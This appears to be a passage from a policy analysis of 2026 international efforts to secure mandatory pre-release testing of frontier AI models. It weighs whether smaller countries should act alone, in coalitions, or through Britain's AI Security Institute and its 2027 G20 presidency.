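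The Call began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries included Finland, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands. By the next day, the signatories were 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They want mandatory testing of frontier models and raise the possibility of an international oversight body. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes them as demanding binding safety measures.

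The Call is not binding. Many of its signatories are in the EU, which can already demand access to a model once it is on the market, so only compulsory testing before release would be new for them. To get it, they would need either American cooperation or a shared rule against buying untested models. The Netherlands signed the Call and is home to ASML, but nothing in the reports suggests that the Dutch offered or threatened anything over chips.

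On 23 September, AI experts and company leaders briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation systems that let states assess frontier models, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The next day, news broke that the White House had asked both men's companies to keep new models from AISI. A chief executive who sincerely supports foreign testing can still give way when the US government asks.

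Since then, countries have mostly followed up in smaller groups. In October, Norway was preparing an AI safety strategy (Urke, 2026, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*), and Canada renewed its partnership with Britain. On 12 November, Britain and Norway issued a statement of intent on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, 2026, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). None of this seems to have produced a binding rule on testing.

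The next large opportunity is Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, which the prime minister wants to use to seek common safety standards. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) added that Britain needs the support of the United States and China to secure global guardrails.

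Acting through the G20 will be difficult because it works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a text. Gideon Rachman writes in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on nothing significant. He thinks smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

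Many smaller partners also aren't G20 members. Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the EU and Kenya through the African Union, while Norway and Singapore can attend only if the host invites them. A country that wants Britain to put testing on the agenda should ask for an invitation early and offer a specific text with the request.

### Alone, in a group or through Britain

A bilateral deal with a lab or the US government is usually the quickest to arrange, and it lets a smaller country ask for exactly what it needs. But the country is in its weakest bargaining position when it negotiates alone. It may also concede something that American officials then expect from its neighbours, and if the deal breaks down, none of its allies has a reason to complain.

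Countries acting as a group can ask for more and share the cost of tests, computers and secure premises. But they first have to agree on what they want, which can take longer than a model stays in use, and they may have to wait for the slowest member's security checks. A small group is easier to hold together than one with twenty members. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, favours different coalitions for different issues. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) is studying how countries at different points in the supply chain could combine their strengths based on mutual trust.

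A partner that works through Britain can use AISI's tools and advice without first building an institute of the same quality. But Britain can't share an unreleased model, and perhaps not detailed test results, without the lab's consent. If the White House asks the labs to stop supplying AISI, every country that relies on it loses that source of warning at the same time. Britain would also choose which risks to test first, and might not prioritise those that matter most to the partner, such as fraud in Swahili.

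A country can do more than one of these. Norway helped launch the Call, began its own strategy and signed a statement with Britain, all within two months. The country of five million people with twenty testers could make its own agreement with a lab on healthcare in its language, since no group would do that work for it. It could also ask Britain for warnings about hacking and biological misuse, which it can't test for well itself.

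A smaller country could use a group of five or six similar countries to share what the labs and American officials have offered each of them, which takes little effort. If one gets 21 days of access to a model before launch, the others will know that 21 days is possible. The members would have to make sure their agreements allow this sharing, because a lab that prefers to deal with them separately will probably ask them to keep the terms secret.
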